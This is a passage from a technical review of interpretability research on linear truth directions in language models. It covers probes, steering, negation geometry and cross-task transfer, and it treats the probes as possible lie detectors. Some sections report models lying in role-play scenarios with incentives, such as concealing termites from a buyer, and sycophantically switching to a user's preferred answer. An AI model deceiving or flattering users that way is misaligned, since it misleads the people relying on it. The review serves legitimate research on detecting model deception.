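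A much smaller change of topic could also make a probe fail. Probes trained only on "larger than" statements did poorly on "smaller than" statements, although the two datasets contain the same numbers and differ in one word. In the 13B model, the axes for these datasets point in opposite directions, so a probe fitted to one will tend to mislabel the other. Probes on the original LLaMA-13B also transferred poorly from cities to negated cities. Training on a dataset together with its opposite improved transfer, as the pooled example would suggest.

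On average, difference in means transferred slightly better than logistic regression and contrast-consistent search (CCS). Truth probes also appear to generalise better in larger models, according to one of the Llama-2 study's two authors, who summarised the comparison of the 7B, 13B and 70B models in a comment on *How well do truth probes generalise*, a LessWrong forum post that extended this work.

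Marks and Tegmark also showed the models labelled examples and then asked them directly whether statements were true. Results depended heavily on the prompt, so the researchers tuned the number of examples for each model and picked the best of five prompts. They then adjusted the threshold so that the model called half the statements true. They compared the results with those of the probes and infer that features other than truth also influence a model's answers.

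The probe accuracies measure how good a direction is, but a working lie detector would need more than a good direction. The researchers subtracted each dataset's mean from its activations and set the threshold at zero, because many of the training sets did not determine where the threshold should be. That mean is easy to compute from 1,496 statements, half of them true, but someone checking a single sentence has no such mean to subtract.

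### Steering the verdict

To test whether the models use these directions, Marks and Tegmark changed activations along them at the end of a statement and recorded whether the model judged the statement true or false. The directions came from statements about cities, but every test statement gave an English translation of a Spanish word, so a direction could have the intended effect only if it also applied to this other kind of statement.

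The score is the normalised indirect effect (NIE), the share of the distance between false and true statements that an intervention covers. The researchers either add the direction to the activations for false statements or subtract it from those for true ones. In the second case,

NIE = (PD⁺* − PD⁺) / (PD⁻ − PD⁺),

where PD⁺ and PD⁻ are the average gaps P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) for true and false statements without intervention, and PD⁺* is the average gap for true statements after the subtraction.

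Suppose the gap averages 0.5 for true statements and −0.3 for false ones, and subtracting the direction lowers the average for true statements to −0.62. The effect is then (−0.62 − 0.5)/(−0.3 − 0.5) = 1.4. A value above 1 means the model now rejects true statements more firmly than it normally rejects false ones.

In the first two rows of the following table, the directions come from cities and negated cities together:

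| Direction | Llama-2-13B, false to true | Llama-2-13B, true to false | LLaMA-13B, false to true | LLaMA-13B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.41 |
| Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Difference in means, likely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The strongest of these interventions moved the original LLaMA-13B from answering TRUE with 77% probability, on average, to answering FALSE with 92%. In Llama-2-13B, difference in means had roughly 2 to 2.5 times the effect of logistic regression. Held-out accuracy would not have revealed this gap, because logistic regression and the covariance-corrected probe are about equally accurate on data like their training set. The gap is consistent with the account of the tilted direction, but the experiment doesn't prove that the tilt causes it.

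Adding negated statements to the training data also improved the directions. In the original LLaMA-13B, it raised the false-to-true effect of difference in means from 0.72 to 0.95, and the true-to-false effect of logistic regression from 0.24 to 0.58. The direction from CCS, which pairs each city statement with its negation, scored 0.70 and 0.96, higher than logistic regression in both tests.

The researchers added the direction at each of the relevant layers, and the residual stream carries every addition forward, so the total shift by the last of those layers could be several times the difference between the average true and false statement. A score of 0.85 therefore doesn't show that a shift the size of one such difference is enough to change the model's answer.

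### The likely-text direction

The last row of the table is puzzling because a direction computed from passages about sweaters and Python closes 70% of the gap between false and true statements in Llama-2-13B, about four-fifths of what the truth direction achieves. The 2023 version of the paper describes the likely-text directions as having much smaller effects than the truth directions. That is right for logistic regression on the same passages, which scored 0.01 and 0.10 in the original LLaMA-13B, but it does not fit difference in means well.

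Nobody has explained the result. One possibility is that an unlikely last token often makes a passage wrong or incoherent, so the average difference between the two kinds of passage includes some of the truth direction. Another is that whether a model labels a statement true depends partly on how likely the statement is. The steering experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because it tested only affirmative statements about translations, for which truth and likelihood usually coincide. Steering on negated statements would be more informative. For now, the evidence that the direction represents truth rather than likelihood comes more from the transfer results than from the interventions.

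### What kind of truth, and why a model would represent it

Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth from being widely believed or easy to verify. They also studied only models from the LLaMA family, so the results may not hold for other models.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reason why a model trained to predict text would represent truth. The researchers suggest that false statements tend to appear near other false statements, so a model that recognises one can better predict what follows. In a corpus of news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict, although this label marks events that did not happen, which is not quite the same as false claims. The researchers then trained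 a one-layer transformer on sequences of two subjects and their attributes, where both attributes were correct or both were random. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches, but truth became linearly decodable only after about 7,500. In a simplified version that they could analyse mathematically, the vectors for a subject and its correct attribute partly cancel. Normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard length, then amplifies what remains and makes the next prediction more confident. They also found signs of the predicted behaviour in Llama-3-8B, where two false sentences before a statement made the correct answer about 4.5 times less likely than two true ones did. Adding a difference-in-means truth direction tended to raise its probability again. Ravfogel and colleagues present this as one possible mechanism, probably not the only one. In their toy model,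 "true" means the attribute that usually accompanies a subject in the training data, so the mechanism would produce a direction for what is mostly stated in the training text, including its common errors.

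## Truth and negation

Levinstein and Herrmann's classifier did worse than guessing on negated statements, as if it tracked whether the names in a statement belong together. If a model's activations contain both this property and truth, a probe trained only on affirmative statements will learn a mixture of the two. "The city of Hanoi is not in Poland" is true, but its two names don't belong together, so the probe's output will depend on which property has more weight in that mixture.

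### A model with two directions

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler describe this mixture with two vectors. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true statements whether or not they contain a negation. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, points from false to true for affirmative statements but from true to false for negated ones. The activation of a statement is then approximately

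h ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P,

where τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector μ is the mean activation of the statement's dataset. Affirmative and negated statements about the same topic count as separate datasets, so μ absorbs both the topic and the mere presence of "not". Relative to this mean, a statement can be in one of four places:

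| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | t_G + t_P | −t_G − t_P |
| Negated | t_G − t_P | −t_G + t_P |

The product τp is 1 for true affirmative statements and false negated ones, which are exactly the statements that are true once any "not" is removed. So t_P tracks the truth of the claim without the negation, while t_G tracks the truth of the whole statement. A feature for whether two names belong together would behave like t_P.

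Bürger and colleagues fit both vectors by least squares. If all datasets have the same size and are half true, the solution reduces to differences in means. Let d_A be the difference in means for affirmative statements and d_N the one for negated statements. Then

t_G = (d_A + d_N)/4, t_P = (d_A − d_N)/4.

### Why the probe can be inverted

A difference-in-means probe trained on affirmative statements has the direction

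θ = (t_G + t_P) − (−t_G − t_P) = 2(t_G + t_P).

Assume that t_G and t_P are orthogonal, so that t_G · t_P = 0. An affirmative statement, with its dataset's mean subtracted, then gets the score

2(t_G + t_P) · τ(t_G + t_P) = 2τ(‖t_G‖² + ‖t_P‖²).

This is positive for true statements and negative for false ones, so the probe classifies affirmative statements correctly. A negated statement gets the score

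2(t_G + t_P) · τ(t_G − t_P) = 2τ(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²).

The sign now depends on which vector is longer. Here are the three possible cases in a space of two dimensions:

| t_G | t_P | θ | Score, affirmative and true | Score, negated and true | Score, negated and false | Probe on negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 4) | 10 | −6 | 6 | Inverted (AUROC 0) |
| (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (4, 4) | 16 | 0 | 0 | Uninformative (AUROC 0.5) |
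| (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (4, 2) | 10 | 6 | −6 | Correct (AUROC 1) |

In the top row, a true negated statement lies at t_G − t_P = (1, −2), so its score is 2 × 1 + 4 × (−2) = −6. Affirmative statements have the same scores in the top and bottom rows, so testing only on them cannot distinguish the two cases.

Pooling equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements again cancels the unwanted feature, so the probe's direction becomes 2t_G. In the top row this direction is (2, 0), so every true statement scores 2 and every false one scores −2.

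The orthogonality assumption only simplifies the score for affirmative statements, because the cross terms t_G · t_P and −t_P · t_G cancel in the score for negated ones. It is equivalent to assuming that true and false statements are equally far apart in both polarities. The derivation subtracts the negated dataset's own mean. If the probe instead used the threshold learned from affirmative statements, its accuracy could differ, but its AUROC would not. Real activations scatter around the four points, so measured AUROCs usually fall between the values in the table.

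Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured an inverted case in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on held-out affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones, where the general direction reached 0.954. The cosine between the affirmative and the negated truth directions was −0.415. If t_G and t_P are orthogonal, this cosine equals

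(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²) / (‖t_G‖² + ‖t_P‖²),

which makes t_P about 1.6 times as long as t_G. The model therefore predicts the inversion that Vicidomini found, though the result comes from a preprint by a single independent researcher and needs replication.

### Tests on new topics and sentence types

Bürger and colleagues used 3,167 affirmative statements on six topics (cities, Spanish translations, chemical symbols, animal classes, inventors and scientific facts) and a negated version of each. Their main model was the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B. They took activations at the last token in layer 12, where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. They got similar results with Llama-2-13B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-27B and the base version of Llama-3-8B, using one layer of each.

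On a topic left out of the fit, t_G separated true from false statements of both polarities with AUROCs near 1. t_P had AUROCs near 1 on affirmative statements and near 0 on negated ones, as its definition requires. In Llama-3-8B, a direction trained only on affirmative statements separated true from false negated statements poorly. This resembles the uninformative case more than the inverted one.

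They then built a classifier called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction). Despite its name, it does not use t_P. It projects an activation on t_G and on a separate direction that distinguishes affirmative from negated statements, then applies logistic regression to the two numbers. The second number lets the threshold for "true" depend on polarity. They compared TTPD with three older methods, all trained on simple affirmative and negated statements:

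| Method | Accuracy, unseen topics | Accuracy, clear lies and truthful replies |
|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| Difference in means | 92.2% | 90.5% |
| Logistic regression | 94.6% | 79% |
| CCS | 84.8% | 73% |

On unseen topics, then, logistic regression did just as well once its training data included negations. TTPD did better than logistic regression and CCS on statements joined by "and" or "or", which were absent from the training data. Its accuracy on German translations, which a native speaker checked, was only a few percentage points lower than on the English originals. It also classified 98% to 99% of comparisons between two numbers correctly, while logistic regression averaged 90% to 92% and varied a lot between training runs. The comparisons separated along t_G but not along t_P, so the model apparently treats neither "larger" nor "smaller" as a negation.

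Difference in means comes close to TTPD in both columns because its direction on balanced data is 2t_G, so the two methods differ only in where they put the threshold. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, likewise found that the two gave similar outputs on a set of yes-or-no questions. Logistic regression is less stable. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) reports that, on unseen types of statement in Gemma-2-9B, TTPD's accuracy was steady from layer 21 onwards, while logistic regression's fluctuated between layers.

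For the test on lies, Bürger and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B 26 role-playing scenarios, each with and without an incentive to lie. In one, an estate agent who needs a sale has to answer a buyer's question about insects in a house with hidden termites. The model wrote four replies to each version, 208 in all. Bürger sorted them by hand and found 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies. The test is demanding because the truth of a reply depends on facts stated in the prompt, whereas the training statements concern facts the model has memorised.

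The accuracy of 93.8% covers only these clear cases. On 18 ambiguous lies, TTPD was right 59% of the time. The model also lied mostly when it had an incentive, so a classifier could have done well by detecting the incentive instead of the lie. The researchers tested this on honest replies given despite an incentive. TTPD classified 82% of them correctly on average, but there were only six such replies, too few to rule out that it was detecting the incentive.

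### What is left after removing both directions

To count the dimensions of truth, Bürger and colleagues removed each dataset's mean and averaged its true and false statements separately, which leaves mainly the variation related to truth. With affirmative statements only, one principal component explained about 60% of this variation. With affirmative and negated statements together, two components explained more than 60%, and their cosines with t_G and t_P were 0.98 and 0.97. Adding conjunctions, disjunctions and German sentences did not produce a third large component. The two components explained only about 10% of the variance in the activations before averaging.

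Up to 40% of the truth-related variation lies outside the two components, and a probe can use some of it. The researchers projected both directions out of the training activations and fitted a new direction to what was left. The new direction separated true from false statements about cities but failed on other topics, which suggests that the activations also contain features that match truth only within one topic. When the training data also included conjunctions, the new direction worked on conjunctions and disjunctions about other topics, so these sentences seem to involve further structure that is not specific to a topic.

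Bürger and colleagues therefore claim only that the truth subspace has at least two dimensions. They did not change activations along t_G or t_P, so their results don't show whether the model uses either direction to produce its answers.

### From layer to layer

All these measurements come from one layer per model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at all 32 layers of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were almost perfect on held-out statements of the same kind from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements about cities, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, but probes in the middle layers transferred well.

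They then measured the share of truth-related variance each direction explains. At layer 7, it was about 0.38 for t_P and 0.10 for t_G. At layer 12, it was about 0.33 for each. By layer 16, t_G explained more, and t_P's share was shrinking.

We can substitute these shares directly into the derivation because, in the two-direction model, the variance along each direction is proportional to its squared length. At layer 7 the difference 0.10 − 0.38 is negative, which predicts an inverted probe, consistent with the measured AUROC near 0. At layer 12 the difference is about zero, so a probe trained on affirmative statements should be close to uninformative. Bürger and colleagues saw roughly this at layer 12 of the closely related Llama-3-8B. At later layers the difference is positive, so the probe should be right. Marks and Tegmark had seen the same sequence in Llama-2-13B, where the truth directions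 for affirmative and negated statements went from opposite to perpendicular to aligned.

Poulis and colleagues conclude that early probes mainly capture sentence polarity, but the early layers are better described as representing whether the un-negated claim is true, without yet combining this with the negation. A feature that only registered the word "not" would be the same for true and false affirmative statements, so it could not separate them.

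Work on how models complete negated phrases suggests how they could combine truth and negation. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) studied prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Attention first moves information from "not" to the word it negates. Attention in the middle layers then carries a representation of the whole negated phrase to the last token. But some attention heads in later layers promote answers that ignore the negation, such as "frog". Llama-3.1-8B preferred the correct answer in 95.2% of affirmative prompts and only 50.5% of negated ones. Blocking later attention layers from accessing most of the prompt raised accuracy on negated prompts to as much as 67.8%. The model can therefore process a negation correctly in its middle layers and still give the wrong answer. Because the task is to complete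 a phrase rather than judge whether a statement is true, these results are only indirect evidence about truth directions.

### Is the truth subspace fixed?

The layer-by-layer shares undermine the idea that truth occupies a fixed two-dimensional subspace. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions have similar strength only around layer 12, with t_P dominating in earlier layers and t_G in later ones. Poulis and colleagues therefore interpret the two-dimensional picture as a transitional stage in the model's processing. The two directions together also explain only about half of the truth-related variance at layer 7, compared with about two-thirds at layer 12. These results don't count against the general direction, and training on both polarities remains a good way to find it. However, the published shares cover only one model, and the transition may occur at different depths in others.

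This also complicates comparisons between models. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about each of six topics and tested them on the negated versions, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. The probes succeeded on no topics in Llama-2-7B, four each in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in the instruction-tuned version of the 70B model. They conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently across negation, and that failures depend more on the model than on the type of probe. But they used only one layer per model, layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B. If t_G and t_P are about equally strong there, small differences between topics could decide which probes succeed, and a later layer might have given a better result. Their experiment can't separate the effect of a model's capability from the effect of how far the transition has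 progressed at the chosen layer.

The count of two truth directions isn't firmly established for later layers either. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports five mutually orthogonal directions in Llama-3.3-70B that each separated true from false statements across several domains.

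## How far truth directions transfer

A truth direction that works on negated statements may still fail on equations, conversations or answers the model wrote itself. Some researchers report a single direction that works across dozens of datasets, while others report that each task has its own. The studies use different models, layers and prompts, and their labels also mean different things.

### Given statements and the model's own answers

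In most of the experiments on cities and translations, researchers supplied the statements, and the labels marked each one as true or false. In other studies, the model answered questions in its own words, and the labels marked each answer as correct or incorrect. Poulis and colleagues call the first target input-truth and the second output-truth.

A probe could detect false statements that a model reads but fail to detect the model's own mistakes. A model that processes "The city of Paris is in Australia" has probably learned that Paris is in France. A model that names the wrong author of a novel often hasn't learned the right one, so its activations may contain nothing that contradicts the answer. A probe might still predict the mistake if the activations reflect that several answers were about equally likely. Such a probe would measure the model's uncertainty, so it would miss any error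 that the model had learned as a fact.

Bao and colleagues used both targets. They trained probes on simple affirmative and negated statements in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them unchanged on given statements joined by "and" or "or". All the probes beat chance, though on three of the six topics they did better with "and" than with "or". The training data had covered every fact in the joined statements, so this tested transfer to new sentence forms, not to new facts. Bao and colleagues also tested the probes on questions, supplying one right and one wrong answer to each MMLU question and having the model generate 20 answers to each TriviaQA question. They describe the overall transfer as strong, but Poulis and colleagues, reviewing the same results, call it weaker for the question sets than for the joined statements.

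Bao and colleagues also ran a control on given statements about animals, using a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. Their probes reached an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.58 on held-out statements, compared with 1.0 in the trained model. The truth direction the probes found in the trained model therefore depended on what the model had learned in training.

### Conversations, premises and typos

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, built short conversations around 5,202 statements. Each conversation ends with an assistant saying something true or false. The researchers wrote the text in advance, so a "lie" here is just a false statement. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B, probes trained on bare statements transferred well to these conversations. Transfer was very poor when small talk followed the false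 statement, even for probes trained on the short conversations.

All these probes used the activation at the last token. If a model stores a statement's truth value at the closing punctuation, as patching in Llama-2 suggested, a probe applied after later small talk uses the wrong activation. The probes may therefore have failed because of where they were applied, and the direction may still be intact at the earlier token. Consistent with this, transfer from short to long conversations improved a lot when both ended with a fixed phrase asking the model to check the conversation for lies. A control phrase asking the model to count letters also helped, though less, so part of the gain came from giving every input the same ending.

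The sentences before a statement also affect its probe score. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) placed premises before statements and applied three probing methods to four models. The scores responded to supporting and contradicting premises, as they should, but irrelevant premises also shifted them considerably. In an intervention, a premise's position along the truth direction partly determined the position of the related statement. Unlike probe scores alone, this is evidence that the models use something along these directions when they combine sentences.

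Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, measured something other than transfer. They altered given statements with typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order or translation into French and Spanish, then trained new probes on the altered text and tested them on text of the same kind. A low score therefore means that true and false statements have become hard to separate, whatever direction one uses. To estimate how unusual each version was, they computed its perplexity,

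PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁ … uᵢ₋₁)),

where P is the probability that the model gives to token uᵢ after the tokens before it. A text of three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if the model had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time.

On Azaria and Mitchell's statements, probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started with an AUROC of at least 0.96, which fell as the statements' perplexity rose. The same decline appeared across ten models and four datasets. It was steepest in the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, and about as steep for exam questions the model answered correctly as for all the exam questions. Translation made true and false statements harder to separate without making them less probable. Negation had no effect on a retrained nonlinear probe, which supports the view that Levinstein and Herrmann's classifier failed because of its training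 data.

Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is itself fragile. However, the typos in their test statements may hide which city or element a statement is about, so a model could know the fact well but fail to recognise the misspelt name. Ordinary paraphrases would keep the names intact, but the researchers left them out because it is hard to generate unusual paraphrases automatically without changing the meaning.

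### Arithmetic and counting

Poulis and colleagues kept the wording regular and varied how much work it takes to evaluate each statement. Their city statements range from single facts to counting problems such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Their equations have one to three operations, as in (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13, and the false ones are wrong by at most 10.

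In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes for equations and counting became accurate in much later layers than probes for single facts. At layer 25, a probe trained on equations with one operation separated true from false city statements, including negated and joined ones, with an average AUROC of 0.96. But it did much worse on equations with two operations and worse still on those with three. A probe trained on equations with two operations didn't do much better on those with three, staying below 0.65.

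Counting gave a similar result. With a list of two cities, the model can check whether both are in the country without counting. A probe trained on such lists was almost perfect on them, but its performance fell as soon as the lists had three cities and was only 0.57 with five. A new probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82, so the activations contained information about truth that the first direction missed.

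Missing facts can't explain the decline, because all the city tasks draw on the same knowledge. The model may not finish counting or calculating by the time it reaches the full stop. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the model's own true-or-false answers, so their results don't show how much of the decline comes from the model's limits and how much from a change in the truth direction. The harder statements are also longer, which could contribute.

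### Asking the model for a verdict

The same researchers then placed each statement between the question "Is the following correct?" and the cue "Answer:". For simple facts, the resulting probe directions were almost perpendicular to those from the bare statements, but several different wordings of the question produced closely aligned directions. Transfer from arithmetic to city statements improved. Probes trained on one-operation equations now scored 1.0, and those trained on two operations, which had transferred weakly before, scored 0.96. Transfer to the counting tasks remained poor.

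Two controls show that the effect needs both the question and "Answer:". When the researchers dropped "Answer:", the directions stayed close to those from bare statements. When they instead replaced the question with random words, the directions moved somewhat but transfer did not improve. A plausible explanation is that the model prepares a "yes" or "no" at the last token and uses the same "yes" for statements about equations and cities. Marks and Tegmark had found that activations at the end of such prompts already encode the coming answer. If this explanation is right, the probes detect the model's answer about a statement, which matches the truth only when the model is correct.

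### The model's own answers

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) studied probes that predict whether a model's own answer is correct. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered questions from seven datasets covering trivia, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics, and another language model graded the answers. For each dataset, the researchers trained a logistic regression probe on the last-layer activation at the token that ends the answer. Probes trained on one trivia dataset also worked on the others, but those trained on biology or mathematics mostly worked only on their own dataset. Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave similar results.

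Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5, while two trivia sets exceeded 0.7. "Orthogonal" is a strong word for this, because two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of magnitude about 1/√3584 ≈ 0.02. A cosine of 0.4 would be substantial overlap. Azizian and colleagues also fitted sparse probes, which set most weights to zero, and found that most pairs shared fewer than 15% of their nonzero entries. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because many entries carry similar information and a sparse probe may use different ones each time.

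The transfer tests are more convincing than the cosine similarities. A probe trained on six tasks performed much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. A more flexible network, which routed each input among 16 small classifiers, did no better. The best weighted sum of the other six directions, chosen using labels from the seventh task, also did worse than the seventh task's own probe. But a single probe trained on all seven tasks did almost as well as seven separate ones, so one direction can work for all seven if its training data includes them all.

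Azizian and colleagues used probes to filter a model's answers on a new task, aiming to accept less than 30% of the wrong ones. Their most cautious method accepted 9% of the wrong answers, but only 24% of the correct ones.

### Correctness directions from multiple-choice tests

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, also report nearly perpendicular directions, in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They present their method partly as a way to detect hallucinations, meaning a model's confident errors. But the answers in their main experiments come from multiple-choice tests, so those results concern text given to the model. For each test, they used about 50 questions to compute a difference-in-means direction between right and wrong answers.

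They compared the directions for ARC-Challenge (school science), MMLU biology and TruthfulQA. Most of the cosines were below 0.17 in size, and the largest was 0.31. They then used the science direction to choose answers on other tests. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with choosing the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability:

| Test, with supplied answers | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
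|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| MMLU world history | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |
| TruthfulQA | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| TruthfulQA, using its own direction | +41.5 | +38.1 | +44.9 |

Armstrong and colleagues argue that the cosines predict this pattern, but the Qwen column conflicts with this claim. Qwen's science and biology directions had a cosine below 0.16, yet the science direction raised accuracy in biology by 20.4 points. Sampling noise may partly explain the low cosine. With 50 questions or fewer, each estimated direction contains random error, which pulls the cosine towards zero even when the underlying directions agree.

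In one experiment, the model generated five answers to each TriviaQA question, and the researchers used the science direction to pick one. The picks were 35.3% accurate, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answers. Picking a correct answer whenever the five included one would have given 46.7%. The researchers blame the format, since free answers are longer and more varied than the options in a test.

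### The truthfulness spectrum hypothesis

Ying and colleagues propose that models have truth directions of varying generality, some of which work in all domains, some in a few, and some in only one. A probe trained on a single domain would then combine general and specific directions. If it fails in other domains, the specific directions may be the cause, and a general direction may still exist.

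To test this, they assembled given claims of five types:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides");
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level");
- logical (if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C);
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor");
- ethical (whether an action, such as lying to a jury, is wrong).

Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 claims for each of the first four types, and the ethical claims came from an existing dataset. The researchers placed each claim in the assistant's part of a chat.

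They added two kinds of lying, which use different targets. In sycophantic lying, the model first answered a science question, then received it again from a user who claimed relevant expertise and preferred a different answer. The model switched to the user's answer in 8.5% of cases, and these answers counted as lies. The label therefore records whether the model abandoned its earlier answer, which may have been wrong. Expectation-inverted lying instead uses given statements after the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". The user now expects falsehoods, so a true statement counts as the lie.

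In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 in its own domain. Probes also transferred well among the five types of truth. For example, a probe trained on definitional claims scored 0.99 on empirical ones. But probes trained on these five types scored only about 0.55 on both kinds of lying. A single probe trained on all the domains did about as well as the best separate probes.

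The labels for inverted lying run opposite to literal truth, so a probe that tracked literal truth would score close to 0, and one that tracked what the user expects would score close to 1. The observed score of 0.55 fits neither pattern. The instruction to be dishonest seems to have changed the activations enough that the probe no longer separates the statements, much as the question about correctness did in the experiments by Poulis and colleagues.

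Part of the gap for sycophancy seems to come from the training that turns a base model into a chat model. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional claims detected sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models. In the chat versions, their AUROC was 0.62 for the 70B model and 0.59 for the 8B model.

### A cosine that takes covariance into account

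Ordinary cosines treat every dimension alike, but activations barely vary along most of them. Ying and colleagues estimate that their data effectively occupy fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. Two probes can disagree along the rest with almost no effect on their scores. The researchers therefore compare two probe directions w_A and w_B with the Mahalanobis cosine similarity,

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) √(w_BᵀΣw_B)),

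where Σ is the covariance matrix of all the test activations, true and false together.

Suppose that activations have two uncorrelated coordinates, with variance 4 along the first and 0.01 along the second, and that the probes are w_A = (1, 3) and w_B = (1, −3). The ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so the two directions look almost opposite. The adjusted one is

(4 − 0.09)/(4 + 0.09) ≈ 0.96.

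The second number describes the probes' behaviour better. A typical statement at (2, 0.1) scores 2.3 on one probe and 1.7 on the other, and a statement at (−2, 0.1) scores −1.7 and −2.3.

Across pairs of datasets, the adjusted cosine predicted the transfer AUROC with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. Much of this success comes from the formula, which is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe ranks the test statements well, another whose scores correlate closely with it usually will too, giving it a high AUROC. Researchers need a probe trained on the test domain to compute the measure, so they can't use it to predict whether a detector will work in a domain without labels.

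The result still shows that low ordinary cosines, such as those in Armstrong and colleagues' study, are poor evidence for the common inference that a model represents the truth of different subjects separately. The failures that Azizian and colleagues found are harder to dismiss, because the researchers measured the drop in AUROC directly. A better cosine would describe those failures more accurately but would not remove them.

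### Finding and steering the general and specific directions

Ying and colleagues looked for truth directions that work across all domains and for ones that work in only one. They trained a probe on all domains, projected its direction out of the activations, trained another on what remained, and repeated the process. The first general direction had accuracies from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on a test in which the model hides insider trading. After they had also removed directions shared by several domains, new probes still did well in their own domain but were close to chance elsewhere.

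To look for directions shared by some types of truth but not all, Ying and colleagues erased all linearly usable information about one type and retrained the probes. Probes for the other types still worked perfectly in their own domains, but they no longer transferred to some of the other domains. The types of truth therefore seem to share directions in partly overlapping groups. The evidence for directions specific to one type is weaker, because a direction that works on a single dataset could just reflect a habit of wording in that dataset. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that claims written by a model may contain such cues.

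They then steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer), with both answers supplied. Adding domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and adding a general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, since a rise of 0.05 multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by e^0.05 ≈ 1.05. The gains came mainly on questions where the model already favoured the right answer.

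Ying and colleagues suggest that a general direction is useful for monitoring a model but not for steering it, though their explanation of the result is narrower. The test contains only factual questions, while the general direction also contains variation related to sycophancy, and steering with the sycophancy-specific direction did even more harm. Marks and Tegmark's steering experiments, in which a direction from city statements reversed verdicts on translations, used a different outcome measure, so the two results don't contradict each other.

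### Does the hypothesis reconcile the findings?

The most direct conflict is between Azizian and colleagues and Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024). Azizian and colleagues found that training on mixtures of six tasks did not help with a seventh. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu and colleagues trained probes on more than 40 datasets and obtained good results across tasks and domains. According to Ying and colleagues, probes trained on a single dataset in that study lost about 25% in accuracy on new data. It is not entirely clear whether the study's probes target the truth of the model's own outputs or of statements given to it. The abstract refers to the model's correct and incorrect outputs, but Poulis and colleagues group the paper with studies of given statements.

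The spectrum hypothesis offers a simple reason why 40 datasets might succeed where six fail. Suppose that the direction for each task is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and a private part of length 2, all at right angles to one another. Any two tasks then have a cosine of 1/5 = 0.2. Averaging the directions for n tasks leaves the shared part unchanged and shrinks the private part to 2/√n, so the cosine between the average and the shared part is

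1/√(1 + 4/n).

This is 0.45 for one task, 0.77 for six and 0.95 for forty. On this account, both groups could be right about their own data, and a useful general direction could exist even if pairwise cosines are close to zero.

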